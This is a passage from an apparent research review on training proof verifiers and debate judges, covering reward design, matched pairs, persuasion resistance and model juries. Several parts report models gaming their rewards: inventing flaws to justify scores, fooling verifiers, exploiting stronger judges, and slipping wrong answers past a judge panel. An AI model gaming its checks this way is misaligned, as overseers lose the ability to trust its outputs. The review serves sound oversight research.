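| Test | Untrained | Trained to solve problems | Trained on human step labels | Trained on Lean labels |
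|---|---|---|---|---|
| New proofs with Lean labels | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| Olympiad proofs graded by people | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench (short solutions) | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Training the model to solve problems raised its accuracy on such problems from 30.0 to 47.5 per cent but did not make it a better judge. Models that write better proofs tend to reject more bad ones, but training a model only to write proofs evidently doesn't guarantee that it will get better at rejecting bad ones.

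The Lean labels are noisy. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labelled wrong from each of the two most common categories, it judged 13 of the 30 in each category to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the gain may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels. The practical benefit was small. Given 16 proofs of the same problem, the verifier picked a correct one 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for a random choice. These scores do not specifically measure how well it finds missing cases, and no model was being trained to fool it.

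### Rewards for the verdict alone

A whole-solution verifier reads the complete proof and accepts or rejects it. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had their model write a long review before its verdict but rewarded only the verdict. A model that guesses would earn this reward half the time, whatever its review contained.

The reward reinforced some very bad reviews, in which the model repeated itself, interrupted itself or gave a verdict with almost no justification. Training often collapsed within five to ten updates after these problems became visible. Yang and colleagues therefore added a second model that withholds the reward from such reviews. The second model does not check the mathematics, so a fluent review that reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason still earns full reward.

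Their largest verifier judged 82.4 per cent of 238 proofs correctly, up from 72.5 per cent before training. The figure doesn't separate missing cases from wrong calculations. Three language models labelled the training proofs, giving five verdicts on each, and the researchers kept only the proofs with unanimous verdicts. People agreed with 94.3 per cent of the labels they checked. But if all three models miss a subtle flaw, the proof enters the training data labelled correct, and the verifier learns to accept that kind of flaw.

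### Rewards for a real objection

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score it. A score of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 means fatally flawed. If an expert gave the proof s and the verifier gave it s′, the reward was at first

1 − |s′ − s|.

This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right score, invent a flaw to justify it, and still earn full reward. Shao and colleagues closed it with a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the flaws a review cites exist and justify the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of reviews, then multiplied the verifier's reward, the expression above, by the meta-verifier's rating.

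Suppose a six-step proof fails because step 5 leaves out a case. The table shows what three reviews of the proof would earn under each kind of reward.

| Review | Verdict alone | Steps and verdict (*LeanPRM*) | Score and checked objection (*DeepSeekMath-V2*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the missing case at step 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents an error in step 2 and rejects everything from there | 1 | 0.48 | 0 |
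| Approves the proof | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average rating of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to get higher ratings without writing better reviews.

The verifier then supplied the reward for the prover, a model that writes proofs. The prover also had to review its own proof, and its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus up to 0.24 for an accurate self-review. A prover that wrote a worthless proof and rated it worthless could earn 0.24, while one that rated the same proof perfect would earn nothing. But if the verifier mistakenly scored the bad proof as correct, the prover could earn the full reward, so the verifier had to keep improving.

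In the last two rounds of training, the models produced all the labels for new proofs. The verifier reviewed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the objections. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no review found a real problem, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but if every review missed a flaw, the verifier would again have been trained to accept it.

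This is the best evidence so far about a trained verifier facing a model that adapts to it. Experts graded the final proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the prover had learned mathematics and not just how to fool the verifier. But nobody asked the prover to defend a false answer, as a debater must. The experts also saw only the highest-scoring proofs, and the search could stop early only when a proof passed 64 reviews. If each review had an independent 5 per cent chance of catching a flaw, the flaw would get past all 64 about 4 per cent of the time, and a kind of flaw the verifier could not recognise would always get past them.

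In 2026 Kong and colleagues trained a verifier with a similar reward that compared its explanations with experts' written analyses. The experts read every proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, because the first mistake in a proof is often a minor slip and the fatal one comes later. The table shows how the verifier's results on 94 held-out proofs changed as the researchers added each component.

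| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 76.1% |
| Reward for the verdict | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| Reward for the explanation too | 72.1% | 66.1% |
| More proofs labelled by experts | 79.8% | 56.8% |
| Repaired proofs added | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| Accepts only if eight reviews all accept | 85.0% | 79.4% |

For comparison, GPT-5.5 rejected 80.0 per cent of the invalid proofs and accepted 63.2 per cent of the valid ones. Rewarding the explanation helped only slightly, by at most four or five proofs in a small test. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples helped more. Models produced these by correcting flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions. The researchers added them because most of their difficult examples were invalid, which had taught the verifier to reject too many proofs. The repaired proofs may also have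 helped because they look much like the flawed originals, so the verifier could no longer rely on length and style to tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

### Pairs that differ in one link

Matched pairs apply this idea, and the earlier argument about monitors could supply one. Its final step, to a single monitor that catches everything, is invalid in the original but valid if we add the premise that the monitors can be ranked. The step is worded identically in both versions, so a judge who looks only at that step will give both the same verdict and be wrong about one. To get both right, the judge has to connect the step with a premise that may be many pages earlier.

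E-Closure, the training method of Chu and colleagues, uses pairs to teach a model to answer questions. It makes three kinds of change, which the earlier question about the two films can illustrate:

- Change the evidence, for example by giving Norman Jewison a later birth year. The first step that depends on this fact must change.
- Change what the question asks for, for example to the name of a director. The reasoning must pursue the new target.
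- Change the reasoning so that it concludes that Nicole Holofcener was born first. The answer must become *Please Give*.

Let u₁ and u₂ be the original and changed inputs, and z₁ and z₂ the outputs that fit them. Write ℓ(z | u) for the average log probability that the model gives each token (a word or part of a word) of z after reading u. Besides learning to produce the right outputs, the model pays a penalty unless

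ℓ(z₁ | u₁) − ℓ(z₂ | u₁) ≥ 0.5 and ℓ(z₂ | u₂) − ℓ(z₁ | u₂) ≥ 0.5.

With a margin of 0.5, each token of the fitting output is, on average, about 1.6 times as probable as a token of the other output. The second condition prevents the model from preferring z₁ for every input.

Chu and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on the 866 questions from their earlier count of failures, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader. The table gives averages over the models and question sets. A response is reliable if every step is sound and the whole is sufficient. The last two columns show how often every step was sound but the whole was insufficient, first as a share of all responses and then as a share of responses in which every step was sound.

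| Training | Correct answers | Reliable responses | Sound steps, insufficient whole | Same, among locally sound responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 70.0% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Imitating good responses | 87.8% | 81.9% | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Preferences between whole responses | 90.5% | 81.2% | 11.6% | 12.5% |
| E-Closure | 92.8% | 89.0% | 6.2% | 6.5% |

Training the models to imitate good responses gave them sounder steps and more correct answers, but it nearly doubled the share of responses whose steps were sound yet together were not enough to support the conclusion. Better step-by-step reasoning therefore does not ensure that the whole argument is valid. E-Closure avoided most of the increase in these failures. Its rate of 6.2 per cent was higher than the untrained models' 5.4 per cent, largely because the untrained models wrote fewer responses with sound steps. Among responses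 whose steps were all sound, E-Closure failed slightly less often than the untrained models.

The changed questions seem to matter most. In a test on one of the models, leaving them out of the paired comparisons cut reliable responses from 87.3 to 81.2 per cent and raised the failure rate from 6.4 to 10.4 per cent.

E-Closure trains the model that answers, so its use for judges is an inference that still needs testing. A version for judges might show an argument with and without one link and require the verdict to change. The third kind of change would need care, because the trained models always preferred the answer that fitted the altered reasoning, even though the original evidence contradicted it. That preference is correct when judging whether reasoning supports its answer, but a judge trained only to do this would accept any conclusion that followed from false premises. The test also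 covered only honest mistakes, with no debater looking for links that the pairs had left out.

### Weak judges and opponents that adapt

One way to prepare a judge for a debater that adapts is to train the two together. *Reinforced Adversarial Learning*, the method in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), trains a judge alongside the model it scores. Training was sometimes unstable. In an experiment on grant applications, the rate at which the generated text fooled a judge rose and fell repeatedly. Larger judges gave better rewards, and some tasks needed a judge much larger than the model it was training. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the judge is supposed to be weaker than the model it oversees.

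In the experiment on judges that reason before scoring, Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could learn to exploit much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. Their reasoning judges worked well as a source of reward only if they had learned from the stronger model's written reasoning as well as its scores. This fits the results on checked objections, where the judge also needed to learn why a verdict was right.

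A weak model might be more useful as a critic than as a judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revises. On 60 competition problems, comments from a model that could solve only 40 per cent of them raised the stronger model's accuracy from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent, a gain of two problems.

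On a test of following instructions, the gain was much larger, from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent, but the comparison model had no chance to revise its answer. When Jin and colleagues allowed 16 attempts and deliberately reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, at least one attempt succeeded 88.0 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent without comments or revision. Much of the benefit on this test may therefore have come from the chance to revise. The quality of the comments mattered more on difficult science questions, where the harmful comments did slightly worse than none.

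### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured how models respond to both misleading and helpful persuasion. On a set of knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97 per cent of its correct answers after three misleading messages and corrected 99 per cent of its wrong ones after three helpful messages.

The researchers then trained the model on examples of rejecting misleading appeals and accepting corrections. Its accuracy on safety questions after misleading persuasion rose from 4.2 to 76.5 per cent. But they had written all the appeals beforehand, using the same techniques for training and testing, so the persuader could not look for a new weakness. The appeals were also short messages in favour of an answer, with little structure to check.

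Training models only to resist persuasion makes them too resistant to good persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) found that Llama 3.1 70B adopted misinformation 61 per cent of the time before training, 15 per cent after resistance training, and 23 per cent after balanced training, which also teaches models to accept good persuasion. But the models trained only to resist did poorly on a test with equal amounts of good and bad persuasion. Balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9 to 63.9 per cent.

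Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a balanced model changed its answer when it considered the new answer likely and its current one unlikely. This is sensible for trivia questions, but it amounts to belief bias, and a debate judge trained this way might never learn to examine the argument itself.

Other attempts have had the same difficulty or mixed success. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer were also less likely to adopt a right one, so a measure that seems to make a model more discriminating may only make it less likely to change its answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), researchers trained models to resist persuasion by identifying rhetorical tactics. The training worked much better for a large Qwen model than for a small one, and for two of the models a written instruction worked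 better than training.

### Instructing judges

Instructions can make a judge less accurate. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small models as judges and told some of them to be strict. When Phi-4-mini reasoned before its verdict, this instruction cut its accuracy from 87.6 to 75.7 per cent, apparently by making it doubt correct answers. None of the six instructions they tried had much effect on Qwen3-14B.

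General advice has not helped people much either. In the earlier studies, asking readers to check a proof hardly changed how they read it, and warning clinicians about a model's poor record helped only one of them. More specific instructions may work better. Chu and colleagues gave their annotators written definitions and a fixed order of checks. The annotators judged the steps first, then whether the reasoning addressed the question, and then whether it established the answer. Their agreement was 0.73 for the steps, 0.74 for addressing the question and 0.80 for establishing the answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People given clear questions about the whole argument can apparently answer them as consistently as questions about single steps.

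These responses were short, though, and came with all the evidence needed to check them, and no debater was trying to mislead anyone. Even so, nearly a third needed another person to settle a disagreement or inconsistency. It would be fairly easy to give debate judges the same list of checks and test whether they catch more invalid arguments, including after debaters have practised against judges who use it.

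Shao and colleagues helped their human annotators differently, by showing them problems the verifier had found. They argue that checking a stated objection is easier than finding one. An opposing debater gives a judge the same help, but both annotators and judges may still overlook a flaw that nobody has mentioned.

### Juries of models

A jury helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 89.5 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time. In June 2026 Laddha and colleagues tried all ten three-member juries drawn from their five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 per cent, a difference of about 39 verdicts in 64,824, which could easily be chance. The judges mostly made the same mistakes, so voting could correct few of them.

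Two of the three models in the best jury came from the same family, which may explain some of the overlap. Some of the shared mistakes may also be errors in the automatic marking. The judges had a reference answer or solution to compare with, so the test is weak evidence of whether juries notice an argument that fails as a whole.

Much stronger models also make overlapping errors when checking proofs. On 200 proofs from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol each mislabelled between about 20 and 28 per cent, and all four mislabelled 26 proofs in common. If their errors were independent, the expected number in common would be less than one. The dataset's labels may be wrong for a few of the 26, but if the rest are real errors, a jury of all four models would have got them all wrong.

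When Laddha and colleagues had judges criticise one another's verdicts and vote again, every group did worse than its best member alone. The best group, made up of copies of a single model, scored 87.0 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for that model by itself.

When an argument needs a unanimous vote to be accepted, one judge can block it by noticing a flaw that the others miss. Kong and colleagues used this rule for their eight reviews, and it caught more invalid proofs but also rejected slightly more valid ones. The rule works only if at least one reviewer can see the flaw. In Zhou's earlier experiment, a model in training learned to get more wrong answers past all three judges on a panel.
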